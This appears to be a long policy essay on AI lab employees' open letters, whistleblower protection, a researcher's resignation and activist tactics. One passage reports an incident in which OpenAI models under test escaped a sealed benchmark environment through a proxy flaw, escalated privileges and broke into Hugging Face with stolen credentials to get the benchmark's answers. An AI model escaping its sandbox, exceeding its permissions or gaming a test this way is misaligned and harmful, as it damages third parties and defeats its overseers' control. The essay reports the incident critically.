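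The July 2026 statement is weak evidence that people will sign without a strong whistleblower law, because chief executives signed it too and signers had little reason to expect punishment. The 37 people who backed SB 1047 against their employers did take a risk, so their support is better evidence, but it does not show how many of their colleagues stayed silent out of fear.

The OpenAI agreements do not settle the question either. The right-to-warn letter appeared only weeks after the company dropped its threat, which fits the view that contracts had kept people quiet. But the scandal also angered people and attracted press attention, which alone could have led to the letter. Two of the former OpenAI employees who signed still withheld their names. They may have remained afraid because a private company largely controls when staff can sell their shares.

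Fear and tone can also combine to keep employees silent. An employee who fears losing a job or a visa needs a strong reason to help a campaign, and contempt from the campaigners could be enough to put them off, while an employee with good legal protection can more easily ignore an insult. If so, a better whistleblower law would make harsh language less damaging to campaigns, though nobody has tested this.

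ARI supports Grassley's bill, but it missed an opportunity by leaving whistleblower protection out of the minimum demands in its September letter to the Senate. Even an employee who disliked the letter's accusation against the labs could have seen a practical benefit in such a demand.

Legal protection also helps campaigns less than it helps regulators. A researcher can send a hidden test result to California's attorney general without dealing with a campaigner, and SB 53 keeps the report out of public records, so the state may act on it without campaigners learning that it exists. Grassley's bill would be more useful to campaigners because it would protect information given to any member of Congress, including the sponsor of a safety bill, but it does not list state legislators as recipients. California's general statute protects testimony to a public body that is holding a hearing, but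 only if the employee reasonably believes that the testimony reveals a violation of law.

An insider who gives a campaign new facts about a danger that breaks no law often has no legal protection. They have to trust the campaigners to keep their name secret and describe the evidence accurately. Polite language may help build that trust, but access to a lawyer probably helps more. AIWI directs insiders to legal and financial help, much of it free, and runs Third Opinion, a service that lets them put questions anonymously to independent experts without revealing confidential information.

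## What mild wording gained and what it cost

More than a thousand employees of rival AI companies published Pacing the Frontier on 28 July 2026. It is the largest employee statement so far, and its signatories asked for very little and chose their words carefully. It is therefore campaigners' best chance to see how much support mild wording can attract from insiders, but so much else was unusual that summer that the effect of the wording is hard to measure.

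### The Hugging Face breach

The labs had been issuing warnings since the spring. In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In June, it called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

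On 21 July OpenAI disclosed a more alarming incident. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well AI agents can exploit software vulnerabilities. At least one of the models was set to refuse less than usual. The test environment was supposed to be sealed, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in a cache proxy, a server that stores copies of files for other machines. They used it to gain extra privileges and reach a machine with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face might host the benchmark's answers, The Decoder reports.

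Using stolen credentials and further exploits, they broke into Hugging Face's production systems to get those answers. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own and reported it to law enforcement, days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Nolan reports that several outside safety experts told *Fortune* the episode may have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company has promised to pause development until it has better controls. OpenAI has not confirmed this, but Sam Altman said the breach forced the company to pause its model training for a time.

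### One request to Washington

The signatories published their statement a week after OpenAI's disclosure. The text on the statement's website is mostly explanation. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that the abilities of AI systems might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They said that society may need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the means of slowing down together do not exist yet. They therefore asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

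The words "pause" and "stop" do not appear in the text. "Slow" appears once, in the passage saying that no company wants to slow down alone. The signatories did not mention Hugging Face, human extinction or any bill.

The key word, "pacing", came from inside the labs. Jasmine Wang, who helped lead a safety programme at OpenAI, coined it, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter that Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote after OpenAI fired them in October. Wang co-wrote the letter, so the credit is partly Wang's own claim. Anthropic had also argued in June that the world lacked the tools to pace AI research deliberately.

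Mowshowitz thinks the wording usefully distinguished preparing for a slowdown from starting one, and "pacing" from "pause", "slowdown" and "shutdown", terms that many lab employees reject. Someone who thinks a slowdown is years away, or doubts one will ever be needed, could still sign.

The signatories also left the tools undefined. One would probably be a way to check that a developer is keeping to an agreed limit. Mowshowitz points to research from Soares's organisation, MIRI, which found that someone can reproduce a model's internal calculations exactly if the developer reports enough information. In principle, an inspector could rerun part of a developer's work and check the results against what it reported. Other tools would be legal measures. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed, warned that a coordinated slowdown raises antitrust problems, since competition law restricts what rivals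 may agree among themselves. Dean Ball thought the United States and China would be enough countries to start with.

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, openly gave the signatories organisational support, and early news reports such as The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* named both.

### Who signed, and how many

On the first day there were 1,134 signatories, of whom 867 gave their names and 267 did not, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list. Anthropic accounted for 533, OpenAI for 330, Google for 191 and Meta for 62. The other 18 worked for companies such as Thinking Machines, Microsoft and Amazon. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was missing. A few of the named signatories gave only a first name, and one OpenAI researcher appears as Roon, an online pseudonym. (Roon signed with a real name, but the organisers thought the pseudonym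 was cooler.)

By 2 August the total had reached 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*), including that of Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder now at Safe Superintelligence. No later exact total seems to be available, but Korbak and colleagues put the number from OpenAI at 394 in October. About six in seven of the August signatures were there on the first day, so the organisers had probably collected most of them privately before publication.

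The list of signatories starts with chief scientists and company founders, but it also includes recruiters, account executives and a content producer. Mowshowitz reprinted Andrew Trask's estimate of the share of each company's staff who had signed by the evening of 28 July. Trask divided the number of signatories by the company's headcount on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatories | LinkedIn headcount | Estimated share |
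|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4% |

LinkedIn headcounts are rough because they may include contractors and former employees who haven't updated their profiles, and they miss anyone without a profile. The Google figure is the least reliable. Google has far more than 10,219 employees, so the headcount presumably covers only Google DeepMind, but some signatories work elsewhere in the company, including at least one in its cloud business.

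Trask's counts of signatories are also approximate, because Trask searched the web page for each company's name. The page repeats an employer's name under each personal comment, so the search may have counted some commenters twice. That may explain why Trask found 20 more OpenAI signatories than akrolsmir did on the same day, or more people may have signed between the two counts. None of these errors is large enough to change the main result, which is that a small minority signed at each company and that the share was much higher at Anthropic than elsewhere.

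The share who signed was probably higher among people who train or test models, because the headcounts also include sales, legal and office staff. Mowshowitz noted that far more than 4% of the best-known researchers signed.

### Why 2024 is a poor comparison

The SB 1047 statement of September 2024 had 113 signatories, and Pacing the Frontier started with ten times as many. But the labs had grown a lot in the meantime, so between 2024 and 2026 the share of staff who signed only tripled at OpenAI, from roughly 1% to about 3%, and doubled at Google DeepMind, from roughly 1% to about 2%. Even this exaggerates the increase a little, because the 2024 figures for those two companies apparently cover only people who gave their names, while the 2026 figures include anonymous signatories.

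Signatories were also more willing to be named. Six of the 13 people behind the right-to-warn letter withheld their names, or 46%, compared with 24% on the first day of Pacing the Frontier. The drop is steeper if we leave out former employees, since four of the five current employees who signed in June 2024 were anonymous. (But five people are far too few for a reliable percentage.)

More surprisingly, 267 people stayed anonymous even though their own executives were signing. Some may have signed before they knew that. Others may have feared someone other than their employer, such as online critics or immigration officials.

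The SB 1047 statement was just as polite, so mild wording doesn't explain the rise since September 2024. The two statements differ more in what signatories asked for and the circumstances in which they signed.

The danger was one such circumstance. In 2024 the signatories predicted that powerful models might soon help people attack critical infrastructure. By July 2026 OpenAI's models had broken into another company without anyone telling them to. An employee who had hesitated in 2024 could now point to an actual incident, and for OpenAI employees it involved their own company's models.

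Signing had also become much safer. In 2024, 37 signatories contradicted employers who were lobbying against SB 1047. Two years later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the statement. OpenAI and Anthropic then officially endorsed it. Anthropic said that its own research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Since the signatories backed no bill, the two companies' lobbyists had nothing specific to oppose.

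The differences between companies fit this explanation. The share of staff who signed was highest at Anthropic, where the chief executive and several co-founders signed and the company endorsed the text. OpenAI also endorsed the text, but news reports do not name its chief executive among the prominent signatories, and a smaller share of its staff signed. The share was lowest at Google, which does not seem to have endorsed the text. But Anthropic also attracts people who worry about AI, so its staff might have signed at a higher rate whatever its executives did.

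Employees had also begun to organise before anyone offered them such a mild text, as the February letter about military uses of AI shows. Some of the growth in numbers since 2024 may come from this habit of signing letters together.

The best evidence that the wording itself mattered is that some signatories would probably have rejected a stronger version. Amodei is the most important of them. In an essay of 30 November, he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). He seems unlikely to have signed a text that asked for an option to stop.

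Others had doubts even about the mild version. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response to a crisis. The Decoder reports that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing the tools voluntarily before the government got involved.

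Doubts like these may be common among the signatories, but we can't tell, because only 70 of the 1,134 people on akrolsmir's copy left a public comment. But some employees who commented would have signed something much stronger. Alex Zhao of OpenAI, for example, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

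### What the signatories left out

The signatories could have named a bill. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) reports that Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July in direct response to the Hugging Face breach, and that a version of the FRONTIER Act followed later that day. Both bills were only five days old when the statement appeared, and most signatories had probably signed before reading either carefully. But because the statement named neither bill, a sponsor of either could cite the signatories' fears but not their support.

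Employees could have filled this gap later, but apparently none did so as a group. Lab employees do not seem to have published a statement supporting any of the three federal bills that Hashim and colleagues compared in December. The most prominent collective text by insiders since July is the letter from the three people OpenAI fired. They addressed it to OpenAI's own safety committees and advisory council, and it was about whether staff could still raise concerns and work with outside experts.

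Signing the mild statement evidently did not stop some signatories from going further. In September, a few weeks after signing, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

Amodei has come closest to legislation. His November essay proposed principles for AI laws, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. They include required risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with much the same access as employees, and a speed limit to keep AI research from becoming fully self-improving. The last two resemble provisions of the SAFE AI Act. But a company can endorse principles and still oppose any particular clause, and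 Amodei is an executive, so his essay does not show what his staff would support.

The signatories also assigned no fault. They blamed the competitive pressure that "each company—and country" faces, a week after OpenAI disclosed a hack that Senator Bernie Sanders later called a clear violation of federal law. They could have asked OpenAI to say whether the breach had crossed its "critical" threshold, and to keep its promise to pause if it had. The hundreds of signatories from OpenAI would have been well placed to make this targeted criticism. Most of them would probably have refused to sign such a demand, and executives at the other labs might have thought it inappropriate to lecture a rival.

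A legislative campaign can still cite the statement, which assigns no fault, to argue that even well-meaning companies need a law that binds their rivals. But the statement gives legislators no reason to doubt the labs' voluntary commitments in the meantime.

### Signing alongside management

The 37 employees who contradicted their companies over SB 1047 were credible because they had something to lose. Most of the signatories of Pacing the Frontier agreed with their employer in public, so their signatures add less to what a legislator would hear from the company's lobbyists. It is also unclear how independent the text was. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Altman told reporters on 29 July that OpenAI researchers had helped to shape the letter, but Axios' other report on the same remarks has him crediting OpenAI itself. The text is still an employee statement if a few researchers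 helped with the wording in their own time, but it is partly a corporate position if the company's policy or communications staff negotiated it.

OpenAI's other positions that month suggest that it gave up little by endorsing Pacing the Frontier. Days earlier, companies including Microsoft and NVIDIA had published a letter arguing that the government should not restrict open-weight models, and OpenAI later added its name, as Willison notes. Developers cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them, so open models would make any agreement on pacing much harder to enforce. Axios accused Altman of trying to take both sides of the argument. Anthropic did not sign the open-weights letter, which makes its endorsement more convincing.

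Google and Meta employees showed more independence, since neither company seems to have endorsed the statement. On the day it was published, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was promoting widely available "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against a future controlled by a few companies and governments. The 62 Meta employees who still signed were at least speaking without the company's official approval, though they were not defying its lobbying against a bill, as Meta's three signatories did in 2024.

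The companies' approval also made the statement easier to attack. Adam Thierer, a critic of AI regulation, called it outrageous for the country's two leading labs to ask the government to promote limits on the whole sector, according to The AI Daily Brief. An employee statement that the labs had refused to endorse would have been harder to portray as an attempt by big companies to keep out competitors.

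The distinction between pacing and slowing soon disappeared outside the statement. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, explained on the first day that the signatories were not calling for a stop. But ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report, began with staff urging the government "to slow the pace". Sanders soon went further and spoke of a pause button. This may help a campaign that wants a slowdown, since people who would never have signed a call for one appeared to have made it. It also gives someone like Sawyer, who doubts that pacing would help, a reason to be more careful next time.

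Signing a statement that management liked also did not protect employees who later fell out with management. Jacob Coxon of Anthropic signed on the first day and resigned in protest less than two months later. Jasmine Wang signed as an OpenAI employee and lost that job in October. OpenAI defended the three dismissals as a response to an alleged "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Korbak and colleagues deny being the source of a press leak and write that the firings have made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

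### The charge of orchestration

Justin Wang's 29 October article in the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper, mainly accuses effective altruists of a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. (Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Many of them worry about catastrophe from AI.) Wang claims that a network of funders, nonprofits, political committees and researchers exploited the Hugging Face breach, Pacing the Frontier and Coxon's resignation to gain influence over AI policy.

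Much of the detail comes from public records:

- Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015 and spoke at one of the movement's conferences in 2016. From 2024 to 2025 Hedley was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried. Hedley also advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic organisation of Dustin Moskovitz.
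- Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, gave money in April to the Jobs and Democracy PAC, a political committee. Most of its funding comes from Public First, which in turn gets most of its money from Anthropic.
- Encode AI lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its financial supporters.
- Anthropic ranks second among the campaign contributors of Ted Lieu, who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and first among those of Representative Jay Obernolte, who introduced the FRONTIER Act that day.

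These facts show that the organisers belong to a small, well-funded world in which people know one another. Some signatories do too. Joe Carlsmith, who signed as an Anthropic employee, used to work at Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. But none of the links shows that a funder proposed the statement, chose its words or told anyone to sign it. People who share a fear of AI will tend to fund the same groups and sign the same letters whether or not someone is directing them.

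Some of the links are also weaker than they look. FTX collapsed in 2022, before Hedley joined Longview. Obernolte fits poorly in the alleged network because his June draft would have overridden state AI laws, and Encode signed a letter in September urging the Senate to preserve them. Hedley and Adler both used to work at OpenAI, which is a simpler explanation of how they could find lab employees willing to sign.

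Wang's article is inaccurate about the statement. Wang writes that 1,300 employees called on the government on 28 July to slow AI down. The first day's total was 1,134, and they asked for the means to slow down, which several of them hoped never to use.

The word "premeditated" is partly fair. The organisers must have done a lot of work before publication to have so many signatures on the first day, and the idea of pacing tools was circulating at Anthropic in June. But OpenAI itself disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and nobody has shown that the organisers expected it. Drafts, dates and invitation emails could show whether they began work before 21 July. An earlier start would not in itself be sinister, because gathering a thousand names from rival companies takes some planning.

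The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made an earlier version of the charge in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026). He argued that Coxon had belonged to an organised ideological group before working at OpenAI or Anthropic, and had timed his resignation with the group's help. Goertzel accepted that Coxon's fears seemed heartfelt. This is consistent with his charge, because a person can sincerely hold a belief while belonging to a movement that shares it and accepting the movement's help with publicity.

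Neither Guidelight nor Encode appears to have replied publicly to Wang's article. The closest thing to a reply is from Robert O'Callahan of Google, who defended his fellow signatories' sincerity against the broader suspicion that they had hidden motives, though he can speak only for people he knows.

Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, draws the opposite conclusion from similar connections, arguing that the movement has grown too close to the AI companies and that other people should lead the opposition to them. The history of the July statement supports Williams's worry better than Wang's. Apart from the two nonprofits that openly helped, the clearest documented influence on its wording came from OpenAI, according to OpenAI's chief executive.

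## Do insiders withdraw when the whole industry is attacked?

The employees who signed Pacing the Frontier blamed nobody, so we cannot learn from their signatures how lab staff react when someone attacks their companies. Six weeks later, on 8 September 2026, one of them, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X that criticised both Anthropic and his former employer, OpenAI. Coxon, aged 27, had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of racing towards AI that improves itself and of "gambling with our lives".

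### What Coxon's colleagues agreed with

Coxon criticized the labs more harshly than Americans for Responsible Innovation and its partners did in their letter to the Senate eight days later, and he had far more readers. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September.

He also criticized the labs' staff. He wrote that OpenAI's employees "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). He thought Anthropic's employees did understand the stakes but were caught in a race to get there first. He called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

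Harsh words don't always make insiders withdraw. In this case, several people who still worked at the two companies agreed with him publicly and under their own names. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks at length. Joe Benton's reply comes from Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026), and Julie Steele's comes from The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

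| Employee | What they agreed with | What they added |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | Staff really believe that AI could kill all humans | He puts the chance above 10% within a decade. Anthropic is "trying its best" but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. |
| Samuel Marks, Anthropic | Developers believe their technology could cause human extinction | More senior employees are generally more worried. |
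| Joe Benton, Anthropic | Coxon's account is "broadly accurate" | |
| Julie Steele, OpenAI safety team | The industry needs to slow down | She was speaking for herself, not for OpenAI. |

Hubinger began with the words "Jacob is correct here", and the word "here" matters. He was confirming Coxon's claim about what people at the labs believe. In the same post he defended Anthropic as doing its best, which is hard to square with Coxon's verdict that it is not acting responsibly. Marks also described beliefs, and Steele's remark was about the pace of the whole industry. Benton came closest to accepting everything Coxon had written. (paddo credits Marks with the words "broadly accurate" as well, but Lichtenberg gives them only to Benton.)

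Some insiders will confirm that their work is extremely dangerous just after a colleague has condemned their employer for doing it, but we know much less about whether they agree with the condemnation.

Coxon had made it fairly easy to agree with him. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he never claimed the safety work at either company was fake. His complaint was that it could not withstand the pressure to compete. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that a company under pressure to race eventually has to cut corners. A safety researcher at Anthropic could accept all this without admitting to any wrongdoing. Agreeing with campaigners who call the labs' safety teams a sham would require the same researcher to admit much more.

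Hubinger soon qualified his reply in a follow-up post, noting that Anthropic acknowledges the concern in its own risk report but sees little chance of present AI gaining that kind of power. When CNN asked Anthropic for comment, the company pointed it to this second post, according to the CNN story that KEYT carried. Anthropic was evidently willing to be associated with an employee who had just put the chance of its industry killing everyone above one in ten, though it chose the more reassuring of his two posts.

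### Amodei's reply

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than his press office. On 13 September he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" (quoted in paddo). The same day he told CBS News that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks of AI (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026).

Amodei (2026) had given a longer answer a day earlier in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed slowing the rate at which AI models improve because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked systems that nobody asked them to attack. He warned against treating the Hugging Face breach as one company's failure, since similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He wanted every frontier lab to act as if the breach had been its own.

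This is a rare case of a lab's leader spreading blame more widely than he needed to. Most advice to campaigners to target their criticism assumes that staff will resent being grouped with the worst offender. Amodei grouped his own staff with OpenAI's, but he did so while announcing that Anthropic would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, and calling on governments to require the same of its rivals. His readers could conclude that the industry had a problem and Anthropic was dealing with it. A campaigner who spreads blame in the same way doesn't give staff that reassurance.

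Amodei also rejected Coxon's suggestion that a solution might need a temporary ban on improving what models can do, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". paddo concludes that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That seems too strong, because if Anthropic does let outsiders watch its training from the inside, that is a real concession. But the concession was probably not a response to Coxon. The essay ran to about 3,800 words, according to the *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), and appeared only four days after Coxon resigned, so Amodei had probably been working on the plan for some time.

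The chief executive also had reasons to sound agreeable. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the labs were "in full panic" that week about public dislike of AI, and picking a fight with a popular whistleblower would have made that dislike worse.

### Who objected, and who kept quiet

The critics of Coxon named in The Next Web worked outside the labs. Emil Michael, the US Defense Department's chief technology officer, said it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop". Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who has long doubted the industry's claims, took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic way for AI to kill everyone. Later that month, Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, called AI leaders "irresponsible" for frightening the public, according to a Fortune headline. Nvidia sells chips to the labs, but Huang does not work for a lab, and he was criticizing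 their leaders.

Lab employees who resented Coxon's posts had good reasons to say nothing. Anthropic expected to start marketing its shares to investors in mid-October, and companies preparing to go public usually discourage staff from remarks that might affect the price. David Sacks was already demanding that the company pause the offering until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. Anyone who replied angrily would also have been arguing with a post that most of their friends had probably seen.

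This makes it braver of Hubinger, Marks and Benton to have replied as they did, and makes their colleagues' silence hard to interpret. The three are a tiny fraction of Anthropic's staff, and the other employees may have agreed, been angry or been too busy to care.

Safety staff are also overrepresented among those who replied. Hubinger, Marks, Benton and Steele all work on safety. Coxon worked on pretraining, and his former teammates are the people who most directly do what he condemned. Their opinions would be better evidence than Hubinger's of whether an attack on the race offends the people who run it.

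### Criticism from a colleague and from a stranger

Coxon's critics could not call him ignorant, and it was hard to call him greedy because he had given up his whole stake in Anthropic. Shares there begin to vest after six months, and he left after four. He still holds equity in OpenAI. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he told Mills. An advocacy group making the same charge would have lacked his knowledge and would not have made a similar sacrifice.

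In *"It's OK if we say it, but you can't"*, Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson (2002) showed Australians the same critical remarks about Australians, but told some that the critic was Australian and others that the critic was a foreigner. Readers were less defensive and agreed more when they thought the critic was Australian. Psychologists call this the intergroup sensitivity effect.

A follow-up by Hornsey and Imani (2004), *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside*, is more discouraging for campaigners. It described some of the foreign critics as having long experience of living in Australia, but this did not help. Readers seemed to care less about what the critic knew than about whether the critic meant well by the group, and they gave a fellow member the benefit of the doubt.

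If lab staff react the same way, an advocacy group will not avoid their resentment by learning more about the labs. Hiring former employees might help, because a former colleague is closer to being an insider than a well-travelled foreigner is. But people are much more attached to their nationality than to a job that many leave after two years, so the effect is probably weaker among lab staff.

Being an insider was not always enough to get a reply. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". According to paddo, their former colleagues met both departures with silence. Leike's criticism was more targeted because it concerned one company's priorities, while the words Lichtenberg quotes from Sharma do not accuse any company. Neither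 drew the public agreement that Coxon did.

The change by September 2026 was mostly in the setting. OpenAI's models had broken into another company, and more than a thousand employees had put their fears about automated research in writing, with their executives' approval. Lichtenberg adds that public opinion had turned against data centres, which made people readier to listen to a warning about AI. Lichtenberg also raises the possibility of a cascade, in which people come to believe something because they keep hearing it, whether or not the evidence is good. That could explain much of the public reaction, but it explains less well the response of Hubinger and Marks, who replied within about a day, before there were many other insiders to copy. Mowshowitz uses the term "preference cascade", which paddo adopts, for people revealing a view they already held once they see that others share it.

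On that reading, a harsh attack can lead insiders to speak out rather than withdraw, provided it comes from someone they trust and repeats what they already think privately. The wording may have mattered little.

Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wrote that week that AI could soon cause an irreversible loss of control in which most people might die. His warning was at least as alarming as anything in Coxon's posts, but OpenAI still announced that he was joining the board of its nonprofit foundation. Labs and their staff seem to have become used to hearing that their technology might be catastrophic. The accusation of recklessness is probably what hurts, and Christiano's warning, as The Next Web reports it, did not include one.

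Coxon has since become more of an outsider. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he joined a protest at its headquarters that outside activists also attended. The people who replied to him in September were replying to a colleague who had resigned that day, and their replies may not predict how they feel about him as a protester.

### Encode AI on both sides

Encode AI is the closest thing to an experiment involving an outside group. It helped organise the July statement and, 50 days after its release, signed the coalition's letter to the Senate accusing all the labs.

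Guidelight AI Standards, the other organiser of the July statement, was also represented, though less formally, by Girish Sastry, who signed the letter as an individual. Daniel Kokotajlo did the same, according to the list ARI published. Kokotajlo is a former insider who had been severely criticising OpenAI for two years, so we can learn little from his signature about anyone who has not already fallen out with a lab.

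An insider who felt betrayed by Encode could have asked to take their name off the July statement or complained in public, either of which would leave a trace. They could also have privately decided to ignore Encode's next email, which would leave none.

Signature counts are a crude check on whether insiders withdrew. The Next Web put the total at roughly 1,400 in the week after Coxon resigned, slightly more than in early August, but that was before the coalition letter. In a later count for OpenAI, from October, the company still had more signatories than on the first day. Some people may have left while others joined, but there was evidently no mass withdrawal at OpenAI.

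That is weak evidence, because few people would remove their names from one text to protest about another. The July statement was the signatories' own, so someone annoyed with Encode could reasonably still support the statement. A better test will come when Encode next asks lab staff to sign something, ideally in favour of a particular bill. If it invites the same people as in July, the share of earlier signatories who sign again would be informative, as would the reasons others give for refusing. Even then, a lower share might reflect the bill, or fear after the dismissals at OpenAI, rather than the letter.

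There is a decent argument that insiders had little to be angry about. The coalition objected to the labs setting the rules, and Amodei had just called on governments to require other labs to accept outside evaluators. His plan assumes that a company's word is not enough, which is much the same point as the coalition's complaint that the public cannot tell whether labs keep their commitments. Employees are more likely to object to the signatories' claims about past conduct, such as that the companies "have now broken the public trust time and again".

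### The subpoenas of 2025

Encode had been in open conflict with one lab, OpenAI, long before September. In late 2024 it filed a brief supporting Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's restructuring. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote on X in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home that August with a subpoena from OpenAI. OpenAI wanted, among other things, his private messages with California legislators and former OpenAI employees. At the time of the subpoena, Encode was campaigning for SB 53, which OpenAI did not support.

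OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered that Encode had chosen to get involved in the Musk case and that OpenAI was entitled to ask who was behind its critics. Encode denied that Musk funded it.

Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, sided with the critics. He wrote that he was speaking at what was "possibly a risk to my whole career", that the subpoenas did not seem great, and that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

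Achiam evidently wanted to be proud of OpenAI, but he criticised a specific act by the company in defence of Encode, an outside group that was trying to block its plans. OpenAI's conflict with Encode had not turned him against the group. OpenAI had done more to embarrass its own staff than Encode had. Nine months later, Achiam signed Pacing the Frontier, which openly carried Encode's name.

He is one person, and an unusual one, because his job was to think about whether OpenAI was keeping to its mission. But Encode's record evidently did not deter hundreds of his colleagues from signing either.

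All of this concerns targeted criticism, though. In 2025 Encode was fighting one company over its corporate structure and its lawyers' tactics, and an employee could concede those points without thinking worse of their own work. Encode cannot predict from that experience what will happen after a letter that criticizes every lab at once.

The subpoenas may also have discouraged insiders, and a campaign can't undo that with politer language. Cautious former employees will talk less with advocacy groups if a company can ask a court to order the groups to hand over those conversations.

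### Hunger strikes and threats

Protests outside their offices are the harshest treatment that lab staff face in person. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi began one outside Google DeepMind's in London. Trazzi, who also organised the march on three labs' offices, wanted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to promise to stop developing frontier models if the other major labs did the same.

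The strikers' tactics were extreme, but Trazzi's demand for a conditional, coordinated halt was not. It was fairly close to what some of the July signatories told friends they had in mind. An employee walking past might therefore have agreed with the striker about the policy and still found the scene upsetting or manipulative. A campaign needs to know which reaction has more influence when that employee later gets an email about a bill.

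Ten months after the strikes, hundreds of people at Anthropic and Google signed Pacing the Frontier. This is some evidence that the strikes did not turn staff against everyone who wants AI development to slow down. But the strikers had nothing to do with the statement, and we cannot know how many people would have signed without the strikes.

Threats are different, because frightened people do not carefully distinguish moderates from extremists. In November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside their offices after an alleged threat from a man who had been associated with Stop AI, *Wired* reported. Stop AI, which describes itself as nonviolent, said it had already cut ties with him. An employee kept inside that day might well have become warier of every group with "AI" and "stop" or "pause" in its name. The natural response for campaigners is to condemn the threat immediately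 and explicitly, since they lose nothing by doing so.

The clearest example of an insider recoiling is the OpenAI alignment researcher who, after Geoffrey Miller called for shaming people who work in AI, saw no reason to interact with anyone who held such views. The researcher was rejecting those people, not AI safety, which was the researcher's job, or any law. An insider who will not speak to PauseAI may still sign a letter that a professor circulates, so a movement could lose insiders' goodwill towards its loudest members and keep their support for its bills. An organisation that is both loud and dependent on insiders, as Encode now is to some extent, cannot lose that goodwill and keep that support.

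Groups such as Stop AI have little to lose if insiders withdraw. They ask lab staff to resign, so they do not depend on help from people who stay.

### What the radical flank experiments measured

A radical flank effect could work in either direction. Extremists might make moderates look reasonable by comparison, or they might discredit the whole movement.

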